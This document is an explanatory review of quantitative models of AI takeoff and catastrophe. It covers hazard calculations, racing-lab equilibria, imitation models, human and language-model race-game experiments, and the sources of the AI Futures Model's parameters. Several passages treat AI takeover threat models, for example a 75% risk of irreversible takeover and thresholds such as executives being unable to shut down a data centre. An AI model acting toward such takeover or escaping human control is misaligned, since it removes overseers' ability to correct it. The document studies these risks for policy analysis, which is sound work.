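A hazard is the rate at which catastrophe strikes, given that it has not struck yet. Hazards add up over time. At 1% a month for a year, the cumulative hazard *H* is 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*),

or about 11%.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) follows Bostrom in distinguishing state hazard from step hazard. State hazard is the danger of having AI of a given capability in the world, and it accumulates with every month spent at that level. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. It grows with each unit of capability gained, however long the gain takes.

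The choice matters a lot in the ten-doubling toy model, where takeoff lasts 39 months if doublings speed up and 312 months if they slow down. The last two rows of the table add safety research that halves the hazard every two years, and count each doubling's hazard when that doubling ends.

| Hazard | Catastrophe in 39-month takeoff | Catastrophe in 312-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a month | 32% | 96% |
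| 4% per doubling | 33% | 33% |
| 1% a month, with safety research | 21% | 29% |
| 4% per doubling, with safety research | 16% | 7% |

Without safety research, assuming a 1% risk of catastrophe per month gives almost the same total risk for the fast takeoff as assuming 4% per doubling. A reader who saw only those totals would not know that the monthly rate implies a slow takeoff is nearly always fatal, while the per-doubling rate implies that speed makes no difference. Delay reduces the danger only if safety improves enough in the meantime to outweigh the extra months of exposure.

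Delaying superintelligence also prolongs exposure to dangers unrelated to AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the creation of superintelligence as a step risk, one incurred once, which alignment researchers can reduce if they have more time. But state risks, such as asteroid strikes, accumulate during the delay. A simulation that counts only catastrophes caused by AI omits this added risk.

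### Gan's model of racing labs

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, combines state hazard, step hazard and safety research in one model. Capability *F* runs from 0, when AI automates the engineering of machine learning systems, to 1, when it surpasses top human experts in every scientific field. It grows according to

d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*) × (*xK*)^ε.

Here *K* is a lab's computing power, which doubles every six months, and *x* is the share the lab uses for capability research. The exponent ε is 0.5, so four times the computing power doubles the speed of research. The factor φ makes research ten times as fast at the end of takeoff as at the start, because better AI does better research.

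Safety knowledge *S* grows according to

d*S*/d*t* = yield × *y*(*s*),

where *s* is the share of computing power that goes to safety research. The function *y* equals 1 at the usual share of 5% and rises more slowly than *s* does. The hazard at any moment is then

hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × e^(−*S*).

The term *h* is the state hazard. The term with *k* is the step hazard, which depends on how fast capability is rising and is zero during a pause. Safety knowledge reduces both. The total hazard over the whole takeoff is *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is *P* = 1 − e^(−*H*).

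Three labs each choose *x*. Each lab discounts its reward by 0.25% a month, so finishing earlier makes the reward worth more, and it also improves the lab's odds of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain, but each lab's own research adds only a third of the hazard. A racing lab therefore accepts another month of delay only if a month's delay by all three labs would cut cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. Discounting and the shared hazard account for 0.0075 of this, and the prize accounts for 0.075. Under a common rule that gives all labs the same *x* and maximises their joint payoff, no lab gets ahead of another, so the required cut falls to 0.0025.

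In Gan's model, racing labs use half their computing power for capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they use 0.06% and finish in 69 months, with a 5.8% chance. They can finish with so little because computing power keeps doubling whatever the labs do, growing nearly 3,000-fold in 69 months. Raising the safety share from 5% to 25% under the common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%. If the rule may delay completion by at most a year, the best result is a 30-month takeoff with a 47% chance of catastrophe.

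### Where the 75% comes from

Gan provides a table of inputs, which makes it possible to separate what went into the model from what came out. The most important entries, together with the results, are these:

| Quantity | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff at full speed | 18 months | Target from a worked example |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | Target from the same example |
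| Chance of catastrophe with regulation | 40% | Target from the same example, which Gan applies to a 12-month pause |
| Share of computing power that racing labs spend on capability research | 50% | Imposed |
| State hazard as a share of all hazard at full speed | 50% | Assumed |
| Share of hazard in the second half of the capability scale | 75% | Assumed |
| Safety yield | 0.086 a month | Fitted to the 40% |
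| Sensitivity of the prize to arriving early | 0.075 a month | Fitted to the 50% research share |
| Length of takeoff under the common rule | 69 months | Result |
| Chance of catastrophe under the common rule | 5.8% | Result |

*How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 blog post by the AI Futures Project, proposes ways to regulate AI companies. Under one proposal, independent assessors would estimate each company's risk so that the government could cap it. In the post's example, the assessors expect a full-speed takeoff of 1.5 years and a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover, which the regulation could reduce to around 40%. The AI Futures Project chose these figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both takeoff speed and the difficulty of making AI safe.

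Gan scaled the hazard until a full-speed takeoff gave a 75% risk, then chose the prize's sensitivity so that racing labs would go at full speed. The 75% risk for racing labs therefore follows from these choices and is not a prediction of the model. Gan describes the result as an illustrative scenario and its numbers as judgements.

The 5.8% is a result, but it depends heavily on the 40%. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, and a 40% chance to 0.51. Gan supposes that a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, when AI is least dangerous, accounts for the whole difference. A year of safety research must then remove almost two thirds of the future hazard, which requires a yield of about 0.083 a month. Allowing for the small hazard during the pause raises the required yield to 0.086.

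The model keeps that yield constant throughout takeoff, so it extends a guess about the benefit of one year's delay to more than four years. By month 69, safety knowledge has cut the hazard of AI at a given capability and pace to about one eightieth of its level at month 18.

### Which results survive

Even the conclusion that slowing down is safer depends on the 40% yield. If the yield is zero, delay only adds exposure to risk, and Gan finds that not even a common rule would slow the labs down. If delay does reduce risk, the model gives a reason to expect labs to go too fast, because each lab bears only part of the danger it creates and hopes to win the prize. The common rule still reduces risk under several different inputs. If the full-speed risk is 25%, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%. If a full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months, the common rule extends it to 84 months and reduces a 75%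 risk to about 4%.

Gan also reports where the fitting breaks down. No sensitivity to the prize makes racing labs choose the imposed 50% research share if any one of the following holds, with the other inputs at their usual values:

- a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months;
- the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%;
- the chance of catastrophe after the pause is above about 49%;
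- state hazard makes up more than about 79% of the total.

These limits are close to informed people's estimates. Gan notes that the AI Futures Project's published median forecasts for this stretch run from 9 to 18 months, so some fall below the 13-month limit. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, but those figures are not conditional on a full-speed takeoff, so they should be lower than estimates that are. If the blog post had given "around 50%" instead of "around 40%", the calibration would have failed.

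A failed fit does not by itself reverse the policy comparison. When Gan keeps the prize's sensitivity at its original value and shortens the full-speed takeoff to nine months, labs race as hard as the model allows and face a 77% risk, compared with 9.8% under the common rule. But in this check Gan again sets the yield so that a year's pause lowers the risk from 75% to 40%.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how effectively safety research reduces hazard, and asks how effective it must be for a regulator to cap the monthly hazard at roughly 1% per company without delaying any milestone by more than a year. In the same scenario, the regulator can do both only if safety research is at least 0.57 times as productive as the fitted value. This threshold is more useful than a single probability because it shows how much the fitted value can overstate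 the productivity of safety research before the plan becomes impossible.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a rival country to the model, which changes some conclusions. If the rival keeps racing, a cap on monthly risk lowers the leading country's chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the chance for the world as a whole. This is because the cap slows the leader late in takeoff, letting the rival catch up when AI is most dangerous. The paper uses the same figures of 18 months, 75% and 40%, so it does not independently confirm the earlier results. In one example, a pause agreement could last until month 18.9, a figure far more precise than the judgements behind it.

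### Economic growth as the outcome

Economists can avoid estimating the chance of catastrophe by simulating output or investment. Epoch AI's GATE, for example, does not model catastrophe. The research organisation RAND has used Monte Carlo simulation to study who would benefit. Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) models two competing economies to study when an early lead in AGI becomes permanent.

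The simulation tracks the gaps between leader and follower in AI quality, AI use, and hardware. Better AI encourages wider use, which generates experience that improves the AI further, and the profits pay for more hardware. Imitation and the difficulty of expanding quickly work against the leader. Across thousands of draws from wide parameter ranges, Sytsma found that either the follower catches up or even a modest lead grows into extreme dominance. Reinvested profits could produce this dominance on their own, without an intelligence explosion. The follower did much better when it acted while the gap was still small.

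Sytsma assumes that AGI can fully replace human labour and that countries can deploy it reliably, and leaves out misalignment, misuse and loss of control. These findings about competition therefore apply only if the world avoids the catastrophes that Carlsmith and Gan model. They also don't show whether people would live well under a country that keeps its lead.

Growth has a similar weakness as a measure of success. World output could rise twentyfold whether everyone became richer or a single company owned all the gains, and it could keep rising after people had lost control of the economy.

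### What counts as utopia

None of these models has a variable for utopia, so one minus the probability of catastrophe, in Gan's model or Carlsmith's, is not the probability of a good future. In Gan's model, the alternative to catastrophe is survival until the end of takeoff, and the model leaves out any danger after that. In Carlsmith's chain, the other 95% includes worlds in which AI never becomes powerful. It also includes worlds in which AI helps a few people seize power, because the chain covers only takeovers that nobody intended.

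Catastrophe is hard to define too. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation, but this could refer to the best future still possible or the average one. If the average counts, even bad news about the size of the universe could qualify. Using the superforecasters' 40% for the last step in Carlsmith's table and keeping the other five values would reduce the total probability from 5% to about 2%, with no disagreement about what AI will do. Carlsmith considers that step largely a matter of ethics and is reluctant to defer to forecasters on it.

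Deciding when a takeover has happened is similarly difficult. The AI Futures Project mentions thresholds that range from a chief executive being unable to switch off the company's data centre to the deaths of over a billion people. The late thresholds are easier to agree on, but governments may have lost the power to intervene long before they are reached. The same simulation runs would contain more takeovers, and earlier ones, if the early threshold were used.

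Sorting runs into two or three categories makes the cut-offs matter even more. For example, a model might score each future from 0 to 100, with scores that follow a bell curve around 50 and a standard deviation of 20. If a score of at least 70 counts as utopia, 16% of runs qualify. That share rises to 31% if the cut-off is 60 and falls to 7% if it is 80.

Categories also hide improvements within them. A policy that raised every score between 20 and 50 by ten points would help many simulated people, but the share of runs counted as utopias would stay the same with any cutoff between 60 and 80. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) uses a detailed scenario partly to avoid abstractions such as doom and utopia. A single scenario cannot supply probabilities, but readers can judge for themselves how good its ending is. They could do the same with a simulation if its makers published,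 alongside the percentages, what happened in each run, including who held power and whether the damage was reversible.

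## What do agent-based simulations add, and what supports the behaviour of their agents?

The growth equations treat all AI developers as one research effort, which is adequate as long as no developer's choices depend on what the others do. But a lab may cut its safety testing because a rival has, or copy whichever competitor seems to be doing best, and a restriction that binds only the leader may let a follower overtake it. An agent-based model can represent these interactions, but its accuracy depends on how closely its rules match real developers' behaviour.

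### A race with one decision

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a very simple AI race. Each of *n* teams has a capability *x*, drawn at random between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a safety level *q* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *x* − *q* builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *q* and causes a disaster otherwise.

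Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *qe* more to it than losing. The price is an extra disaster risk of ε in the 1/*n* of cases that it would have won anyway. Gain and price balance when *qe*/μ = 1/*n*, so

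*q* = μ/(*en*),

or complete safety if μ is at least *en*. More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous. A large μ makes it safer, because cutting corners gains little when skill decides the winner.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team wins, and its safety depends on its lead Δ over the second. It can afford a safety level of Δ/*e*. Any higher, and the runner-up would gain by dropping enough precautions to overtake it, so a close race is a dangerous one. With μ = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

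| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The surprising result, that information does harm, could not have come from a model of a single lab. It requires teams to work out the equilibrium exactly, as the three labs in Gan's model do. Each team also decides only once, so no team learns from what a rival has done.

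### Copying successful developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) replaces this calculation with imitation. Two developers race through *W* rounds. A safe developer pays a cost *c* in each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one pays nothing and moves at speed *s*, so it needs only *W*/*s* rounds. In each round the two share a market benefit *b* in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize *B*, which they split if they tie.

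Each developer follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then copying the rival's last move. A developer that is always unsafe loses all its earnings with probability *p*, and one that is unsafe half the time runs half that risk. A regulator may also catch an unsafe developer, which then earns nothing in that round.

The model has a population of 100 developers that race in pairs. From time to time one of them compares its payoff with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability

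1 / (1 + e^(−κ × (other's payoff − own payoff))).

The constant κ is the strength of imitation. At κ = 0, a developer has a 50% chance of copying another, whatever either earned, and at a very high κ developers always copy whoever earned more. At 0.1, the usual value in the paper, a developer has a 73% chance of copying one that earned 10 units more. Developers also switch strategy at random, though rarely. Han and colleagues calculate how much of the time each strategy dominates the population.

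The borders between safe and unsafe outcomes take only a few lines of algebra when the prize is much larger than the earnings from single rounds. The average payoffs per round are then roughly these:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | *B*/2*W* | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | (1 − *p*) × *sB*/*W* | (1 − *p*) × *sB*/2*W* |

The factor *s* appears because an unsafe developer earns the prize in fewer rounds. Developers as a group earn more when all are safe if *B*/2*W* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *sB*/2*W*, which means

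*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Imitation favours safety under a stricter condition. Safe developers must earn more than unsafe ones in a population that contains equal numbers of both. Adding up each row of the table gives *B*/2*W* > (1 − *p*) × 3*sB*/2*W*, or

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

For an unsafe developer that is 1.5 times as fast, the two borders are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, unsafe development spreads and also earns developers the most. Above 78%, safe development spreads without help. Between the two, unsafe development spreads even though everyone would earn more if all were safe. Regulation raises developers' earnings only in this middle range. With five teams in each race, the upper border rises to 94%, because one unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones.

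The values of *b* and *c* and the exact size of the prize don't affect these borders, but the length of the race, *W*, does. In a very long race, the prize hardly matters. For such a race with *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and no regulator, the paper's formulas imply that conditionally safe developers can displace unsafe ones once *p* exceeds 25%, while universal safety gives a higher payoff only above 50%. Between those values, the model implies that developers should be encouraged to take more risk. Whether a government should restrain AI companies or encourage them to take more risk therefore depends partly on *W*, which the modeller chooses.

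The recommendation also depends on whose losses the model counts. In a "disaster", a developer loses its earnings, but the model leaves out harm to the public. When Han and colleagues let a disaster destroy the rival's earnings too, the borders for short races did not move, because a safe developer racing an unsafe one has almost no earnings to lose. If the model counted harm to people outside the race, unsafe development would be the best collective choice over a smaller range of risks.

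Imitation is a doubtful rule for takeoff in particular. Developers in the model can see how earlier races ended, but a real takeoff may happen only once, among a handful of companies. Those companies could still copy rivals that seemed successful during the race, but a company can seem successful only because its gamble has not yet gone wrong.

### How people behaved in the same race

The behavioural rule can be tested on people, at least in a laboratory version of the race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers from an online recruitment platform, each playing a company. Of 471 recruits, 340 completed the experiment. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The values of *b*, *c* and *s* were 4, 1 and 1.5, as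 in the earlier model. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round.

Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. The winner, or both players after a tie, then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. A winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

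Many players opened with Unsafe and then responded to their opponents, which the original evolutionary model had not predicted. After seeing this, the experimenters added a fourth strategy to the model that opens with Unsafe and then copies the opponent. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports what this model predicts when imitation is strong. The observed shares below start from the second round.

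| Maximum risk | Share of Unsafe choices in the extended model | Observed share | Expected points each if both always choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.2% | 64.0% | 61.2 |
| 60% | 98.0% | 55.8% | 27.2 |
| 90% | 1.9% | 56.4% | 6.8 |

Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each. At a maximum risk of 90%, two who always chose Unsafe could expect far fewer, yet people still chose Unsafe more than half the time. Even the extended model has a sharp switch between 60% and 90%, which the players did not show. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered the hypothesis that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but the data did not support it. People's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices either.

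The lower-risk version produced more Unsafe play, but the experimenters added it later, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. Once the analysis included players' nationality and other characteristics, the differences between versions were no longer statistically significant.

The opponent's last move did predict Unsafe choices. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe. This result came from an exploratory analysis. The effect was smaller and not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.057) in the type of regression the experimenters had registered.

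The finding in the paper's title is weaker still. After a round in which both players chose Safe, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe. This effect was barely significant when the regression included the player's first move (*p* = 0.048) and not significant without it (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate had the opposite sign.

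The experiment gives some support to models whose agents match their rivals' behaviour, and is evidence against models whose agents switch sharply once risk passes a threshold. Fernández Domingos and Han could bring their model closer to the data only by making imitation very weak (κ = 0.01 instead of 2). At that setting, a player has only a 62% chance of copying someone who earned 50 points more. If there were no imitation and all four strategies were equally common, exactly half of all choices would be Unsafe whatever the payoffs. A model that noisy will therefore produce a rate near the observed 56% to 64% even if its incentives have little effect on choices.

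The players were also not running companies, and a setback harmed only the player who suffered it. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player could stay safe by deliberately finishing half a step behind, but a lab could not escape a global catastrophe by coming second.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

Many modellers now describe a character and its situation to a language model and ask what the character does, instead of writing behavioural rules. This could suit a simulation of AI companies, because their executives are unlikely to take part in experiments. The race game allows a direct check of this method, because language models can play it under the same rules as people.

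Pham and colleagues collected 420 sequences of play from seven language models and compared them with 340 from people. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A simulated race could therefore look cautious or reckless depending on which company's model the researcher used.

Choosing the model whose average behaviour is closest to people's would not solve this. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54% of the time, very close to the human rate. But when Pham and colleagues measured how much each piece of information helped to predict the next choice, the opponent's last move accounted for 48% of the total for people and only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. For Claude Sonnet 5, the opponent's last move mattered about as much as for people (51%), but the model chose Unsafe only 22% of the time.

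People also varied far more than the language models. A clustering algorithm found eleven common patterns of play, all of which occurred among the human players. Three of these patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences, and two covered all of Claude Opus 5's. This matters for simulations of risk because one reckless actor can be enough to start a race to the bottom, and a population of near-identical agents may not contain one. A modeller could mix several language models to widen the range, but the proportions would be another set of parameters to calibrate.

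Giving the agents different personalities can introduce effects that people do not show. Unsafe play was 50 to 98 percentage points higher when the prompt described a company's executive as most tolerant of risk than when it described the executive as most cautious. Among people, measured risk tolerance had almost no correlation with Unsafe play (−0.015). If simulated executives with bold personas race recklessly, this mainly shows that language models follow instructions.

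The models may not even have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. They did not give this test to the seven models in the human comparison, which would probably do better.

Changes to a prompt's format that should make no difference can also affect how agents behave. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had language models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. They gave the agents the same personality in prose, as a bulleted list or as a table. Changing only the format shifted GPT-5.2's rate of cooperation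 by up to 76 percentage points. The same change shifted another model's rate by one point, so we can learn little about one model by checking another.

Researchers often omit such checks. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 simulations of human behaviour that used language models. In 12 of them, a main form of validation was asking people or other language models whether the agents behaved convincingly. In 14, researchers looked for a familiar social pattern but did not measure how closely the simulation matched it, and in 12 they compared the simulation with human data. Larooij and Törnberg judged that even the most rigorous studies did not adequately show that a simulation was accurate enough for its intended use.

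Larooij and Törnberg also warn that a language model may repeat its training data instead of inferring what its character would do. This is a particular worry in simulations of AI races, because the training data of current models probably include many predictions that AI companies will race and cut corners. Agents that do so may be reproducing the theory that the simulation is supposed to test.

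Language models are still useful for finding possibilities that a modeller had not considered. They are evidence of how executives or governments would act only if their behaviour matches that of humans in comparable decisions, and still matches it when the prompt's wording or the underlying model changes. If the simulated actor is itself an AI agent, the simulation should be compared with how that same system behaves in real use.

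### Two tools from ecology

Ecologists have long built agent-based models of animals and trees, and have run into similar problems. One was that published descriptions didn't give readers enough information to rebuild the models. In 2006 the ecologist Volker Grimm and colleagues introduced a standard format for describing models, called ODD ("overview, design concepts, details"). The overview covers the model's purpose, its actors and their properties, and the order of events. The design concepts include what agents can perceive, how they adapt and where chance enters. The details give the starting conditions, the outside data and the full equations or rules for each part.

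To describe a race model in the ODD format, the modeller would have to state whether labs see each other's progress, whether they move at the same time and who suffers in a disaster. Han's model and the human experiment differ on who suffers, which changes which strategies do well. For language-model agents, a complete description would also include the exact model version and prompts. ODD makes a model easier to check and rebuild, but a model can follow the format and still have false assumptions.

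The other tool, pattern-oriented modelling, tests the assumptions. Very different rules for individuals can produce the same overall result, so matching one result does little to identify the right rule. The modeller therefore collects several independent patterns, in both individuals and the whole system, and keeps only the versions of the model that reproduce all of them. A forest model, for example, might have to produce the right mix of tree ages, the right spacing between trees and the right recovery after a storm, all with the same parameter values.

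A pattern in human behaviour helps test an agent's rule only if some plausible rule would fail to produce it. In the race experiment, for example, an agent that ignores everything and chooses Unsafe 58% of the time roughly matches the overall average. It fails to match a second pattern because it does not respond to the opponent's last move. A third pattern, that human winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers, is useless as a test. Unsafe moves a player further, so the random agent's winners would also have chosen it more often than its losers.

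Fitting a separate parameter to every case is the opposite approach. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model how people lose skills when they delegate work to AI. The model has a forgetting rate, and Park and colleagues chose its value separately in four fields so that the model reproduced one observed decline in each. If people delegate everything, the equation for skill reduces to exponential decay, and the required rate is

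forgetting rate = −ln(1 − decline) / time.

This formula gives all four of the published rates:

| Field | Decline | Period | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam performance after using GPT-4 | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Detecting growths in colonoscopies | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.02 per week |
| Spatial memory with satellite navigation | 30% | 36 months | 0.01 per month |
| Pilots' awareness of their situation | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month |

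If the pilots' decline had been 5% or 90%, a different rate would have fitted it just as well. Park and colleagues acknowledge that these fits have "zero degrees of freedom" and argue that their value lies in one structure working across very different timescales. But because the rate can be set freely for each field, the structure would have fitted any decline.

The paper's other test is harder to pass. The model had to fit school mathematics scores from 15 countries, 102 data points in all, with the same three parameters for every country, and it reproduced most of the variation. However, the scores track the spread of the internet, which is very different from delegating work to capable AI. The paper's headline result, a sudden collapse of human skill once AI reaches about 85% of human capability, comes from an agent-based version of the model with assumed values for social pressure and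 for the share of tasks that AI can do.

### Races without a takeoff

Very few agent-based models represent takeoff itself, and none of the race models above does. Armstrong's model treats the whole race as a single decision. In Han's model and the human experiment, an unsafe developer is 1.5 times as fast as a safe one in every round, because AI never helps to build better AI. Larooij and Törnberg do not list AI development among the subjects of their 35 simulations.

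By contrast, the takeoff models from Davidson, Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project simulate AI that speeds up its own development, but they leave out competing labs that respond to one another. Gan models labs racing through a takeoff, but their behaviour follows an equilibrium and the acceleration is an input to the model. In Sytsma's model, one economy's lead over another compounds, but only once AGI exists.

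Combining the two kinds of model could change the agents' incentives. In the race game, a player who is half a step behind stays half a step behind if both players then make the same choices. Suppose instead that two labs follow the ten-doubling toy model, one three months behind the other. At the start, that lag is a quarter of a doubling. If each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last, the follower has completed only six doublings when the leader completes its tenth. If each takes 1.2 times as long, the lag is only a twentieth of a doubling by the tenth doubling. A lab that expects doublings to speed up therefore has much more reason to cut corners early than one that expects them to slow down. No experiment has yet tested how people behave when a lead grows in this way.

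## Where do the parameter values come from, and can data fix them?

Takeoff models need numbers as inputs, and how far to trust a result depends partly on how the modeller got them. A measured parameter has been observed directly, such as the growth of staff at an AI company. Modellers estimate a parameter from a proxy when they observe something related and assume that the relation holds. They elicit a value by asking experts, and fit one by choosing whichever value makes the model reproduce a target, as Gan did with the 75% and 40% risks of catastrophe. Otherwise, they assume a value.

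Where a parameter value comes from determines what could show it to be wrong. Other people can check a measured value by repeating the measurement. A fitted value loses its support if the target it was fitted to turns out to be wrong. An assumed value has neither a measurement nor a target to check, so people can only argue about whether it is plausible.

### Sorting the AI Futures Model

By the count in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, only some of them grounded in data. Two of its makers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, each enter their own values. These six inputs, with values from April to August 2026, show the range of origins:

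| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Current doubling time of METR's time horizon | Kokotajlo 4 months, Lifland 4.5 | Measured, then adjusted by judgement |
| Improvement in AI's research taste per year of progress | Kokotajlo 3.0 standard deviations, Lifland 2.1 | Lifland's from a proxy (how fast AI passed through the human range on other measures), Kokotajlo's higher by judgement |
| Current speed-up of coding from AI | Kokotajlo 2-fold | Mostly elicited |
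| Effective compute needed to automate coding | Varies by run | Fitted to the current speed-up and its growth |
| Time horizon needed to automate coding | Kokotajlo 1 year, Lifland 125 years | Assumed |
| Level at which the coding automation curve flattens out | 105% | Assumed |

The curve flattens out at 105% because, if it flattened out at 100%, AI could not reach full automation at any finite level of capability. METR calls the 105% figure "somewhat arbitrary".

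Kokotajlo's estimate of a twofold speed-up is a judgement about how to weigh sources that differ almost fourfold. The AI Futures Project lists a METR experiment that found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, a survey of Anthropic staff with an average of 4, and a private estimate of 1.7 by Ryan Greenblatt for AI research labour in general. METR thought its own figure was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate the speed-up.

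Proxies can also differ greatly from the quantity the model needs. Tadepalli acknowledges that no estimate exists of σ, the substitutability of research tasks. Models like GATE, which supplies the baseline, base σ on how capital substitutes for labour in the whole economy. The nearest evidence from AI research is a study of how well computing power substitutes for researchers. Its estimate is 2.58 if all research computing counts and about zero if only the largest experiments do. Any value above 1 would make Tadepalli's capability condition hold automatically.

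### The April 2026 change

When the AI Futures Model came out in December 2025, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI would need to complete three-year tasks with 80% reliability before a company could do without human programmers. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut this to one year "due to the impressiveness of Opus 4.6", a new model from Anthropic.

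At the same time, the group adopted a new version of METR's tests, added results for three new AI models and shortened the current doubling time from 5.5 months to about 4. Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo's cut in the required horizon, from three years to one, probably explains only a small part of his shift, because Lifland's date moved at least as far without a reported cut. The cut removes 1.6 doublings, which is about six months at four months each, and less if the doublings are speeding up.

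There is a good case that the cut was a legitimate update. The parameter converts a test result into a claim about real work, and nobody knows the right conversion. If an AI with a horizon of several hours does much more of a programmer's job than Kokotajlo expected, it is reasonable to conclude that full automation requires a shorter horizon than he had assumed.

However, Opus 4.6's measured time horizon had already entered the forecast through the trend. If that horizon impressed Kokotajlo, the same evidence counted twice. Opus 4.6 would justify lowering the requirement only if it was more useful than its horizon would predict, and the update doesn't make that comparison. It also gives no derivation for a factor of three rather than two or ten. The direction of the change was probably reasonable, but readers can't tell how much of its size came from tuning. A rule written in advance would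 have helped, especially if it also stated how disappointing a model would have to be for the requirement to rise.

Lifland's requirement of 125 years shows how little the evidence constrains this number. Raising it from one year to 125 delays the predicted date of automated coding by 14 months, from October 2028 to December 2029. In a reply to a reader, published by the AI Futures Project, Lifland attributed the gap partly to different views of how reliable an automated coder must be, and partly to how to count the time for tasks that many people do in parallel. More test results would not settle this disagreement, because it is mostly about what the parameter means.

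By August, the AI Futures Project had acknowledged that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite one does. It now gives more weight to the speed-up of coding. The forecasters also acknowledged that their existing views might have subconsciously biased their choice of parameters. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Lifland had already seen the output of a simplified version. Choosing inputs blind protects well against tuning, but someone who has worked with a model for months can often guess which way an input will move the result.

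Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster in the group, thought the model's 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030 was too confident and reduced it to 60%. Halstead adjusted the output openly, so readers can see both the model's estimate and Halstead's. Changing the inputs until the model gave 60% would have hidden the original estimate.

### Replacing a guess with a measurement

Lifland considers the rate at which AI's research taste improves to be by far the most important parameter for takeoff. In Kokotajlo's version, lowering it from 3.0 to 2.1 lengthens the time from automated coding to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. Until recently, no one had measured this rate directly.

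*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of research taste, the skill of designing experiments and interpreting their results. Each AI attempted eight AI research tasks written for the study, with 40 hours of computing time on a single chip. The AI being tested could only propose experiments and read reports on them, while a separate AI, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt was the baseline. If the expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score that the AI reached in 10, the AI's taste was 2.

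The best AI, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, the measure had doubled every 3 months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that. Jaffe and Sherburn put the recent trend into the AI Futures Model, which they call a naive substitution. This raised the model's probability that better taste alone would make progress accelerate from 51% to 88%, and moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

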